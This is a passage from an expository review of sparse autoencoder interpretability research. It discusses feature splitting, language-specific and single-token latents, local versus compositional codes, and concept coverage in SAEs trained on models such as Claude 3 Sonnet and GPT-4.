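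Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence about what such latents respond to, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They searched about two million latents across the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B for ones specific to one of 15 languages. To qualify, a latent had to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language. They found 540, an average of just over two per language per layer.

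A language model wrote a description of each latent, and many of the descriptions concern grammar, such as Korean particles and polite verb endings, Hindi postpositions and Turkish suffixes. In the first layers, some Bulgarian latents respond to single Cyrillic letters. Other latents respond to subject or style. A Thai latent responds to the word "Thailand", and two English latents in the last layer separate conversation from formal writing.

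This supports the idea of families that divide by grammar, but the latents for a language often fire on the same tokens, whereas in the 2023 example A/1/3134 fires where A/1/3450 does not. The latents' descriptions had a median accuracy of only about 75% in a test where guessing would get 50%. They are also based on each latent's strongest activations, which can mislead. For example, one "Turkish" latent fires most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages.

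The SAE's training data seems to affect which latents appear. English made up 74% of the data for the Llama SAEs, and German, Spanish, French and Italian made up most of the rest. All five languages had fewer specific latents than the other ten. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English latents may be more granular, so that some don't fire often enough to count as language-specific. Feature splitting would lead us to expect this, since dividing English into finer latents helps an SAE more when it sees more English. But their search discarded narrow latents, so they couldn't confirm it. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent the rarer features of other languages weakly or not at all.

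English is an exception in other ways too. Wong and colleagues found that the top English latent barely fires and that removing the English latents has almost no effect. They think English may be entangled with general concepts. Another possibility is that an SAE trained mostly on English can put what English texts have in common into its decoder bias, which doesn't require any latents to fire.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied Gemma 3 4B's activations at the last token of a prompt asking for a translation into English into a prompt asking for another language. From around the 15th or 16th layer, this switched the output to English in 68% to 94% of cases. Adding a single averaged direction had a similar effect, but no small set of SAE latents could reproduce it. In later layers, they found latents that clearly distinguish between related target languages,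 but changing these at the last token did not change the output language. A latent that identifies a language may therefore have little control over which language the model writes, at least at that position.

### Script or language

A/1/3450 groups Arabic with Farsi and Urdu, which share its script but belong to a different language family. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that grouping by script is typical. They rewrote text from languages such as Hindi and Chinese in the Latin alphabet and compared the language-specific latents for the two versions. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap (latents in both sets as a share of those in either) was usually below 0.3. Shuffling the words within each sentence mattered much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between ordinary and shuffled text often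 exceeded 0.7, so these latents seem to depend more on characters and tokens than on sentence structure.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, got nearly the opposite result with Serbian, which uses both Latin and Cyrillic scripts. In Gemma 3 27B, the sets of active latents had an average overlap of 0.73 when a sentence's script changed, but only 0.50 when the language changed from Serbian to Russian and the script stayed Cyrillic.

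Karne counted every latent active at the end of a sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues counted only latents they had selected for being tied to a language. Many of the latents Karne counted track meaning. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne also notes that romanized text is rare in models' training data, while both Serbian scripts are in normal use. Latents that identify a language may therefore be tied closely to script even if most latents active on a sentence are not.

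Karne used dictionaries of 16,384 latents and found that the pattern held when the dictionary size changed. But that check concerns the overlap between texts and doesn't follow any latent from one dictionary to another. The other studies don't trace language latents across dictionary sizes either. They give good evidence that languages can have families of latents, but they don't show whether those families form by splitting.

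## "The" in mathematics and latents for a single token

Bricken and colleagues traced one family of latents from one dictionary size to the next. A/0 has three latents for tokens in technical writing. The researchers used masked cosine similarity to find latents in A/1 and A/2 that fire on much of the same text. These latents are narrower and divide technical writing by subject.

One of the three, A/0/341, fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose. A/2/15021 is a finer version for machine learning, and two other A/2 latents cover branches of mathematics and physics. Each promotes words that suit its subject:

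| Latent | Subject | Words it promotes after "the" |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | mathematics in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

In a paper on general relativity, "the" is more likely to come before "spacetime" than before "denominator", so a model that can distinguish between subjects can predict the next word better. The match between each latent's subject and the words it promotes is independent evidence that A/2's divisions reflect differences in what the transformer predicts. This family is better evidence of a split than the Arabic family, which has no known coarse latent. As with base64, though, nobody has reported how much of the coarse latent's activity the finer ones cover.

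A/0/341 fires on "special" and "this" as well as "the", and it promotes adjectives such as "latter" along with the nouns. In all these cases, a noun phrase is coming. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe latents in this transformer by what they do as well as by when they fire, which is reasonable when the MLP layer is the last step before the output. Described this way, A/0/341 predicts noun phrases in mathematics, and "the" is its most common trigger.

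The finer dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", because slightly different sets of nouns follow the two articles. For example, "the denominator" is much more common than "a denominator" because a fraction has only one, but "a subgroup" is an ordinary phrase because a group can have many.

### Why the links don't form a tree

Latents also merge, so a latent in a larger dictionary can come from more than one latent in the smaller dictionary, and the links do not form a tree.

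Suppose some text contains two articles, "the" and "a", and two subjects, algebra and gravitation, with all four combinations equally common. One dictionary has a latent for each article, and another has a latent for each subject. The "the" latent and the algebra latent share half of their tokens, so if they fire at equal strength, their masked cosine similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three pairs have the same similarity, which is well above the threshold of about 0.4. The graph would therefore show both article latents splitting and both subject latents forming by a merger, even though the two dictionaries are the same size.

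A further dictionary might have a latent for each of the four combinations. Its latent for "the" in algebra would fire only on tokens where both the "the" latent and the algebra latent fire, so it would link to both as parents, each with a score of 1.

We would therefore expect merging when text varies in two ways at once and a small dictionary doesn't have room for every combination. Bricken and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion by Elhage and others that such latents might form a two-dimensional family, with token as one dimension and context as the other. Some of the merges Bricken and colleagues saw may be of this kind, while others may come from the low threshold, which links latents that overlap only a little.

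### Latents for every " P"

The small dictionaries also contain many latents that each fire strongly on a single token, seemingly on every instance of it, and on nothing else. These latents at first looked like a fault in the method. One fires on the token " P" (a space and a capital P), which appears when the tokenizer splits a word such as "Pattern" into " P" and "attern".

It's hard to see why the transformer would need a latent that responds only to the current token. Such a latent can only shift the next-token scores based on that token. The transformer already has a direct path from each token to the output, which can store how often any token follows any other. Using some of its 512 MLP neurons for the same job would waste capacity.

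Bricken and colleagues explain the puzzle by feature splitting. In their account, the transformer has many features for " P" rather than one, each for a different context and with its own effect on the output. This would be useful because the token after " P" is usually the rest of a word, and the likely words depend on the subject. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each context its own, so a single latent covers them all. In larger dictionaries, that latent splits over several rounds into many " P" latents.

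The same thing happens on a larger scale with common words. A/4 has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, and similar groups for "a", "of" and punctuation such as full stops. The researchers had not expected this when they began. The number is less surprising given the size of the dictionary and how common the word is. A/4 has more than A/2's 16,384 latents, so a hundred latents are less than 1% of the total, while "the" is roughly one word in twenty in English prose. An SAE's training loss is an average over tokens, so a small improvement on "the" has a large effect on it.

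Dooms and Wilhelm think frequency explains single-token latents in general. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in one public SAE for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens. The SAE's error was also lower on more common tokens. In their account, the most common tokens get their own latents, while rarer tokens with similar meanings share latents.

Dooms and Wilhelm's results on dictionary size seem to conflict with the 2023 account. They found that latents tied to one specific token become more common as the dictionary grows, and that the smallest dictionaries are too small to contain them. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found single-token latents in small dictionaries and more specific ones in large dictionaries. But Dooms and Wilhelm tested each token with only a start-of-text marker before it, and counted the tokens that strongly activated each latent. In that test,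 a latent for " P" in one context could look like a latent for every " P". Both accounts could therefore be right if, as the dictionary grows, latents first narrow to one token and then to that token in certain contexts. The two studies also used different models and trained their SAEs on different activations.

### Apostrophes

Cunningham and colleagues found several latents for the apostrophe in one dictionary trained on a Pythia model. One of them, latent 556, fires strongly almost only on apostrophes and weakly on other punctuation. Removing it from the model's activations mainly lowers the score for "s", which usually follows the apostrophe in possessives and in words like "let's".

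This latent misses some apostrophes, and other latents fire on some of those. One fires in words like "I'll" and "they'll", and another in words like "don't" and "wouldn't". Another fires on the apostrophe after a capital O and promotes the rest of names such as O'Brien and O'Connor, as well as of "o'clock". The researchers found it while looking for a latent that fires on the last apostrophe of a test sentence ending in "Dave'".

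Here the context can be as small as the preceding token, and the latents separate apostrophes by what comes next. This is easier to explain than a hundred kinds of "the", because a model that treated all apostrophes alike would make obvious mistakes. But the examples all come from one dictionary, so they show that a single token can have specialised latents, but not that these replaced a general apostrophe latent in a smaller dictionary.

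### Local and compositional codes

Bricken and colleagues themselves asked whether token-in-context latents are real. They took the terms "local code" and "compositional code" from *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note that borrows an example about coloured shapes from Thorpe's 1989 work on neural codes. A local code has one unit for each combination, such as a black circle. A compositional code has separate units for black and circle, and both are active when a black circle appears. For text, a local code has a unit for "the" in physics, while a compositional code has one unit for "the" and another for physics.

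To represent 50 common tokens in 100 contexts, a compositional code needs 150 units, while a local code needs 5,000. If the transformer's code is compositional, then the hundred "the" latents in A/4 are a needlessly complicated description of it.

A local code is sometimes clearly better. "Die" is an article in German and a verb or noun in English, and the two uses share only their spelling. A single unit for "die" would promote English continuations in the middle of a German sentence, and the German unit would have to cancel them. "The" is different because it has much the same function in physics as in mathematics.

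Bricken and colleagues nevertheless believe that the transformer uses a local code for such cases, at least in part, because it allows sharper predictions. With separate units for "the" and physics, the effect on each next word's score is the sum of two effects, one from each unit. Let $s$ be the score for one particular next word, given the current token and the subject. If $s$ is such a sum, then whatever the two effects are,

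$$s(\text{the, physics})+s(\text{other, other})=s(\text{the, other})+s(\text{other, physics})$$

because each side contains the effect of "the" once and the effect of physics once.

Suppose that a word should get +5 after "the" in physics, and 0 after "the" elsewhere or after other tokens in any context. Adding a separate effect for "the" to one for physics can't produce these values. "The" must contribute nothing, because the word should get 0 after "the" outside physics. Physics must also contribute nothing, because the word should get 0 after other tokens in physics. The two effects then add up to 0 after "the" in physics, where the word should get +5.

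Squared error over the three cases in which at least one unit is active is smallest when each unit adds about 1.67 to the word's score. The score then rises by 3.33 where it should rise by 5, and by 1.67 in the two cases where it shouldn't rise. Because scores are logarithmic, the odds of the word rise about 28-fold where they should rise 148-fold, and about fivefold where they shouldn't change. A single unit for "the" in physics can add exactly 5 in the right case and nothing anywhere else.

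The example depends on the case with neither "the" nor physics. If the word's score there can be −5, both sides of the equation are 0 and separate effects work perfectly. For some words, a score that low would do no harm. "Lagrangian" is unlikely after "the" in a recipe, but it's even less likely after "chopped", so a lower score after "chopped" is probably correct. A word like "field" is a better candidate for a local code, because lowering its score everywhere outside physics would spoil predictions in text about farming or football. How much the transformer gains from a local code therefore depends on the word, and one could estimate it by counting how often each word appears in the four cases.

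Olah gives an example where this solution fails. A later unit should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. If colours and shapes have separate units, the inputs for the two wanted cases add up to the same total as the inputs for the two unwanted cases, whatever the weights, so no threshold can separate them. Detecting "the" in physics is more like detecting only black circles, which a compositional code can do by requiring black and circle together.

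The promoted words in the table don't show whether the direction of A/2/2609 is more than a direction for "the" plus a direction for gravitation. If it were just that sum, its logit weights would be roughly the sum of the two sets of weights. Words that are likely both after "the" and in physics, such as "Lagrangian" and "spacetime", would still have the highest weights.

The transformer's structure is a better reason to expect some local coding. The direct path gives each next word an effect that depends on the current token. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, can add an effect that depends on the subject. These two effects add up without the MLP layer, but they can't provide the part of a prediction that depends on the combination of token and subject. The MLP layer can, because its neurons apply a nonlinear function to the current token and its context together.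 Bricken and colleagues likewise note that MLP layers are well placed to detect combinations of several tokens. Training can therefore improve predictions by using the MLP layer for combinations, though it could also store separate effects there.

A local code is also more practical in a small layer than the number of neurons suggests. Olah points out that features that combine freely take up much more room than features that never occur together. A layer of $m$ on-or-off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. Features that can appear in any combination need a pattern for every combination, so there can be at most $m$ of them, whereas there can be up to $2^m$ features if only one can be present at a time. Each position in a text holds only one token, so "the" in physics and "of" in physics can never be active together, which makes them good candidates for superposition.

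Bricken and colleagues raise the rival hypothesis that the transformer uses a compositional code and the SAE turns it into a local one. A local code is sparser because it has one active unit where a compositional code has two, and they suggest that the L1 penalty may push the SAE too far toward sparsity. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports combined latents in SAEs trained on artificial data. If the same thing happens with the 2023 transformer, a better training method might recover separate units for "the" and physics.

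We can't tell which of the two hypotheses is right from the order in which the latents appear, because we would see the same order under both. In a smaller dictionary, token-in-context latents often start out as latents for a token alone or a context alone. If the transformer's code is local, the small dictionary has averaged over many real features. If it is compositional, the small dictionary had the right units and the larger one replaced them with combinations.

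Training a probe, a simple classifier that detects "the" from the activations, would not help either. Olah notes that a linear probe can detect "red" in a purely local code by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and so on, even though no unit represents red on its own.

Dooms and Wilhelm's SAEs, which have a separate term for each token, come close to testing the compositional view. On GPT-2 small, these SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to any single token shown alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 latents from each of several SAEs, without knowing which SAE each came from, on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning). The average score rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE, though the sample is small.

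So much of what single-token latents do can be separated from the context, at least in GPT-2. But these SAEs read the residual stream, which starts as the current token's own vector and has each layer's output added to it, so a separate term for the token is almost bound to help. The 2023 SAEs read MLP activations, which aren't a running total, and the token and its context may be harder to separate there.

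### The transformer with shuffled weights

The control with shuffled weights poses a different problem for the " P" latents, because it also produced single-token latents. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the resulting model. Many of its latents still fired on single tokens, including "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and the researchers could make little sense of them. They concluded that training the model gives its activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

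The shuffled transformer has not learned any features for " P" in different contexts, yet an SAE trained on it still has single-token latents, so splitting isn't needed to explain them. Every token enters the network with its own vector, and even a shuffled network turns that vector into a characteristic pattern of activity. An SAE can lower its loss by storing the patterns of common tokens. A single-token latent in A/0 may still combine several finer features, but the presence of the latent isn't evidence that it does.

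In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how token-specific each latent was by calculating the entropy of its activation over different tokens, using the text on which it fired most strongly. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy tended to be lower in randomised models than in trained ones, meaning that the randomised models' latents were more often about one or a few tokens. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, while in randomised models the latents did not become more complex with depth.

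In one comparison, Heap and colleagues kept a trained model's weights but gave it a new random vector every time a token appeared, so "the" had a different vector at each occurrence. The latents then had consistently high entropy, and a language model's explanations of them did little better than chance. Single-token latents thus seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector, as it does in any ordinary transformer, trained or not. The 2023 transformer has only one layer, so its MLP activations are never far from the token vectors, and we should expect many single-token latents.

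Later work, such as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), studies random baselines in their own right. A baseline can also randomize the SAE instead of the transformer. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Korznikov and others in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations.

The shuffled-transformer control casts less doubt on the mathematics and physics family than on the " P" latents. The family's latents have recognisable subjects and promote words that fit them, whereas the researchers could make little sense of the shuffled transformer's latents beyond the single-token ones. The family is therefore unlikely to be only a product of which tokens are common in the data. But the control doesn't show that the transformer's code is local, because shuffling would destroy a learned compositional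 code as thoroughly as a local one.

The control also doesn't show how much of the growth in "the" latents depends on training. Even with shuffled weights, attention mixes some information from earlier tokens into each position, so "the" in a physics paper produces slightly different activity from "the" in a recipe. An SAE with enough latents might divide "the" by context there too. Bricken and colleagues describe the kinds of latents they found in the shuffled transformer, but not how those latents change with dictionary size. If the number of "the" latents also grew across SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the shuffled transformer, the number in A/4 would be weak evidence of what the trained transformer had learned.

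## Claude 3 Sonnet: San Francisco latents and the rarest concepts a dictionary covers

Most latents of the 2023 transformer are closely tied to particular tokens, but a large model can also represent a place or a person in any wording or language. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that latents for such concepts split too. Their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which they posted as a preprint in May 2026, also measured how rare a concept can be before a dictionary no longer has a latent for it.

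### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on Sonnet's residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute. It also combines the outputs of earlier layers, which helps if the model spreads one feature over several of them.

All three dictionaries use an L1 coefficient of 5, which isn't comparable with the 0.004 used in the 2023 runs because the researchers rescaled the activations. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents fire on an average token, and the reconstruction explains at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

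Many latents in the larger dictionaries are dead, which here means that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The live counts below follow from the dead shares:

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. The team seems not to have seen so many dead latents before. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which set out the training recipe a month earlier, reported that under 1% of latents were dead and that dictionaries of several million latents had caused no problems.

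### The San Francisco family

The study's main example of splitting is a latent for San Francisco in the 1M dictionary, which becomes two latents in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary.

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of San Francisco latents grew by almost exactly the same factor as the number of live latents, and by much less than the dictionary's nominal size. There was about one per million live latents in both of those dictionaries, and one per 1.4 million in the middle one. In this example, splitting therefore didn't take up a growing share of the dictionary. But the researchers picked this one family because it illustrates splitting well, so others may have grown less.

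To find the family, Templeton and colleagues started from the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the 34M dictionary and looked at the latents from all three dictionaries whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity to its own. The closest include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are further away, and those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.

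Latents that are close together in this space tend to be related, but they need not have split from the same latent. Around an immunology latent, for example, the researchers found clusters for vaccines, particular diseases and organ systems, and there is no reason to assume that these were all once a single latent. Lake Tahoe is in the San Francisco neighbourhood without being part of San Francisco, so someone has to decide which nearby latents belong to the family. The researchers give no similarity threshold for this, and they don't report how much of the coarse latent's text the eleven narrower latents cover. The 2023 report, by contrast, compared activations as well as directions for some of its families.

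The broad San Francisco latent doesn't seem to have disappeared here, although the word "split" also suggests that it would. The largest dictionary, the 34M one, still has two latents for places and things in San Francisco, which also fire on the city's phone numbers. When the researchers showed Sonnet a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and filtered out latents that respond to pictures in general, both were among the most active latents, along with the specific one for the bridge.

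Text gives a similar result. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents are for:

- the bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu

In the terms Olah used for black circles, the dictionary has a local unit for this bridge and several other units that could together describe it.

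The bridge latent may have split off from both the San Francisco latent and a latent for popular tourist attractions, as in the 2023 families that don't form a tree. The tourist attraction latent, 1M/887839 in the 1M dictionary, fires on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

### Testing the family by intervention

Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge latent by clamping it, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. At every token, they split the residual stream vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed the latent's contribution to the reconstruction, left the error unchanged and let the model continue. When they clamped the latent to ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

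This is good evidence that the latent's direction affects what Sonnet writes about. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers usually had to set a latent beyond its normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed only one latent, when several related ones would normally be active together.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* doesn't report a clamping test for the San Francisco family as a whole. Clamping each latent in turn, and then the coarse latent from the 1M dictionary, could show whether the members of the family have separate roles. If clamping the Alcatraz latent makes Sonnet write about Alcatraz in particular, the finer division affects the model's output. If every latent produces the same general talk of San Francisco, the division may only be a product of the SAE.

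Two other results give some evidence that the bridge latent reflects something in Sonnet. The researchers trained the SAEs only on text, yet the latent fires on pictures of the bridge. It was also the most active latent, on average, for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in each of several languages. An SAE that had merely memorised common English phrases wouldn't do this. However, a direction made by adding "San Francisco" to "famous bridge" could respond to the same pictures and sentences, so these results don't show that Sonnet treats the bridge as a single unit.

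### The earthquake latents

The same neighbourhood contains a group of earthquake latents from the 4M and 34M dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found no similar latents nearby in the 1M dictionary, and even the closest ones seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

These latents therefore cover concepts the smaller dictionary missed, rather than splitting its existing latents. Claims about what a larger dictionary adds need to distinguish the two kinds of latent. Both are narrow and easy to name, and both have close neighbours, so telling them apart requires a comparison with the smaller dictionary. Later work such as *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* measured how many latents of each kind appear in open models.

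A concept can also first appear in one dictionary and then split in the next larger one. The group of earthquake latents includes some from each of the two larger dictionaries, 4M and 34M, so some of the 34M latents may be finer versions of the 4M ones.

The evidence for novelty relies on decoder directions, which is also a weakness of the evidence for the San Francisco family. The 1M dictionary might have a latent that fires on earthquakes but has a different decoder direction, perhaps because it covers natural disasters generally. Running text about earthquakes through the 1M dictionary and listing the latents that fire would show whether it does.

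### Which concepts have a latent

The researchers also asked how completely each dictionary covers a category, such as the chemical elements. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt that ended with the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent based on the text that activated it. A person judged whether any of the five explanations named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

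The standard was fairly strict. An explanation containing "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while one with "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

They applied this to four categories of between 100 and 200 concepts each: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that have one-word names with few other common meanings, and that vary widely in how common they are. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

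Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent was similar in all four categories. For each dictionary, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

$$f_{50}\approx\frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

The 34M dictionary has 12 million live latents, so the right-hand side is 1/12,000,000. A concept that appears once in 12 million tokens, or about 83 times in a billion, therefore has a slightly better than even chance of having its own latent in that dictionary. For the same chance, a concept must appear about 370 times in a billion tokens with the 4M dictionary and about 970 times with the 1M dictionary.

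Templeton and colleagues then multiplied each concept's frequency by the dictionary's number of live latents. After this rescaling, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, forming an S shape. A concept that appears 400 times in a billion tokens has a rescaled frequency of 0.41 in the 1M dictionary, 1.1 in the 4M dictionary and 4.7 in the 34M dictionary. It probably has no latent in the 1M dictionary, has a roughly even chance of one in the 4M dictionary and very likely has one in the 34M dictionary. A concept that appears only 35 times in a billion tokens has a rescaled frequency of 0.41 in the 34M dictionary, so it is about as likely to have a latent there as the more frequent concept is in the 1M dictionary.

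If the pattern continued, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. If 65% of its latents were dead, it would need nearly three billion in total. Templeton and colleagues describe this as the size needed to "resolve" a concept, which is already an interpretation.

The match with exactly one over the number of live latents may be partly a coincidence, because the search used to count concepts is imprecise. Searching for a name between two spaces misses the name when a comma or full stop follows it, and misses other ways of referring to the concept. It also counts false matches, such as the verb "lead" for the metal. These errors would shift all three thresholds by a similar factor, so the comparison between dictionaries is more reliable than the thresholds' absolute values.

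Some of the 34M dictionary's "dead" latents may only be rare, which would make the count of live latents too low. If a concept appears at random once in 12 million tokens, there is a 43% chance that a sample of 10 million doesn't contain it, and a latent that fired only on its name would then count as dead. Most latents fire on more than one word, so the error is probably smaller than this suggests. The 1M dictionary doesn't have this problem, because a concept at its threshold would appear about ten times in the sample.

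The earthquake latents don't fit the rule very well. "Earthquake" is a fairly common word that almost certainly appears more than once in a million tokens of English, so by that rule the 1M dictionary had a better than even chance of containing a latent for it. Either earthquakes are one of the exceptions that an S-shaped curve allows, or the dictionary had an earthquake latent that the comparison of directions missed.

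Coverage also doesn't measure splitting. If the 34M dictionary has a latent for a rare metal and the 1M dictionary doesn't, the new latent may have split from a broader latent for metals, or it may be the first to cover that text, but coverage rises by the same amount either way. Once a concept has one latent, further splits leave its coverage unchanged, so the eleven San Francisco latents would count no more than one.

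### London boroughs

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs. They found none for the remaining 13 or so.

Templeton and colleagues take the borough result as a sign that Sonnet has many more features than the dictionary contains. In the abstract they added in 2026, they also call their set of latents incomplete. The result shows that the dictionary doesn't have a latent for everything Sonnet knows, but not that Sonnet has a separate direction for each missing borough. The knowledge could lie in the weights of other layers, or the middle layer could represent a borough by a combination of features.

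The researchers point out that if a dictionary had one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state, the two together would identify New York City. A concept without its own latent may therefore still be present in the reconstruction. One could test this by training a simple classifier to identify each borough from the reconstructed activations. If it succeeds for a borough with no latent, the dictionary expresses that borough through several latents at once.

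### Where the extra latents go

Zipf's law may explain the shared curve. Under this law, the nth most common item in a population is about 1/n as common as the first. If a dictionary with N live latents covered the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues offer this only as speculation. The explanation also assumes that each concept has one latent, but San Francisco has eleven.

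*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models training as dividing N latents among features of different frequency, which allows for both splitting and new coverage. Some of these features may be manifolds, meaning continuous, curved families of representations that no single direction captures. An SAE can keep improving its reconstruction of a manifold by placing more latents along it.

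In the model, the ith most common feature has a frequency $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If it has $n_i$ latents, the remaining error on it is proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. A large β means that the first few latents do nearly all the work. The best division minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,n_i^{-\beta}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_i n_i=N$$

At the minimum, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

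$$n_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below −1 and the sum over all features is finite. Each common feature then keeps a fixed share of the latents, so its family grows in proportion to N, while the number of features covered grows more slowly. If β is larger than α, rare features take up a growing share of the dictionary, and the common families grow more slowly than N.

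The San Francisco family, which kept its share of live latents, looks like the first case. But a family of seven or eight latents would have suggested the second, and the count depends on where the neighbourhood's edge is drawn. The frequency threshold can't distinguish the two cases, because it can fall roughly as 1/N in either if the smaller of α and β is close to zero. Counting the members of a few hundred families at all three dictionary sizes would be a much better test.

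The 2025 paper leaves open which case applies to real SAEs, because nobody knows the true frequencies of a model's features or the shapes of its manifolds. In its experiments with artificial manifolds, extra latents soon stopped helping when the points also varied in their distance from the origin. If real manifolds vary in the same way, common features wouldn't take up most of a large dictionary.

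### Whose frequency, and how much training

Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on a mixture of text much like Sonnet's own training data, so a concept that is rare in one is rare in the other. The latents could therefore be missing because the SAE saw too few examples of the concept, or because Sonnet itself never learned a clear feature for it.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) changed the SAE's training data but not the model. They further trained an existing SAE for Gemma 2B, with 16,384 latents, on 13.9 million tokens of web text that a search had selected as similar to physics papers. For comparison, they further trained another copy on general web text. They then listed the ten tokens that each latent promotes most and counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared in at least one list. The SAE trained on physics-like text covered many more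 of the rare tokens, which were often physics terms.

Since both SAEs take activations from the same model, the SAE's training data must matter. The model's training data can also matter, because an SAE can't recover a feature that the model never learned. The measure also differs from the one used for Sonnet, and a latent can promote a rare physics term without representing that concept.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar result for images. It tried to match latents to the labels in a collection of bird photographs. The method retrieved four pictures for purple underparts, and none showed a bird with them. The paper attributes this to the collection having too few such birds for the SAE to learn a dedicated latent.

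The length of training is another possible cause. Templeton and colleagues extrapolated from smaller runs to choose the number of training steps for the 34M dictionary that would give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They don't give the lengths of the three runs, but in their tests the best number of steps and the best number of latents both rose with the amount of computation. The larger dictionaries therefore probably trained for longer and on more examples of each rare concept.

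The default settings in Anthropic's recipe show why this could matter. Training runs for 200,000 steps with up to 4,096 activation vectors in each, or about 820 million vectors in total. A concept that appears once in 12 million tokens would turn up about 68 times. One that appears once in a billion tokens would most likely turn up once or not at all, which is too few times for a dictionary of any size to learn a latent for it.

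Templeton and colleagues suggest that if a concept must appear in the training data some fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. In that case, the lower threshold in larger dictionaries could equally be due to more training data. Training all three dictionary sizes on the same number of tokens, and one size on several different amounts, would separate the two effects.

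Differences in training length also complicate comparisons of how finely two dictionaries divide a subject. Anthropic found that in some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the two terms of the loss, reconstruction error and the L1 penalty, by less than 1%, but cut the number of latents active on a typical token by 30%.

### A dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4

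*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 16 million latents that OpenAI researchers trained on GPT-4, using activity from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the latents were dead, which leaves about 15 million live ones, more than the number of live latents in Sonnet's 34M dictionary.

To keep latents from dying, they initialized each latent's encoder vector parallel to its decoder direction and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others. Without such measures, as many as 90% of latents died in some of their tests.

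*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* doesn't report any feature splitting. The researchers also trained smaller dictionaries on GPT-4, including one with about a million latents, but they didn't trace latents from one size to another. The paper does say that latents get "sparser and more specific" as dictionaries grow, and that the typical latent fires less often.

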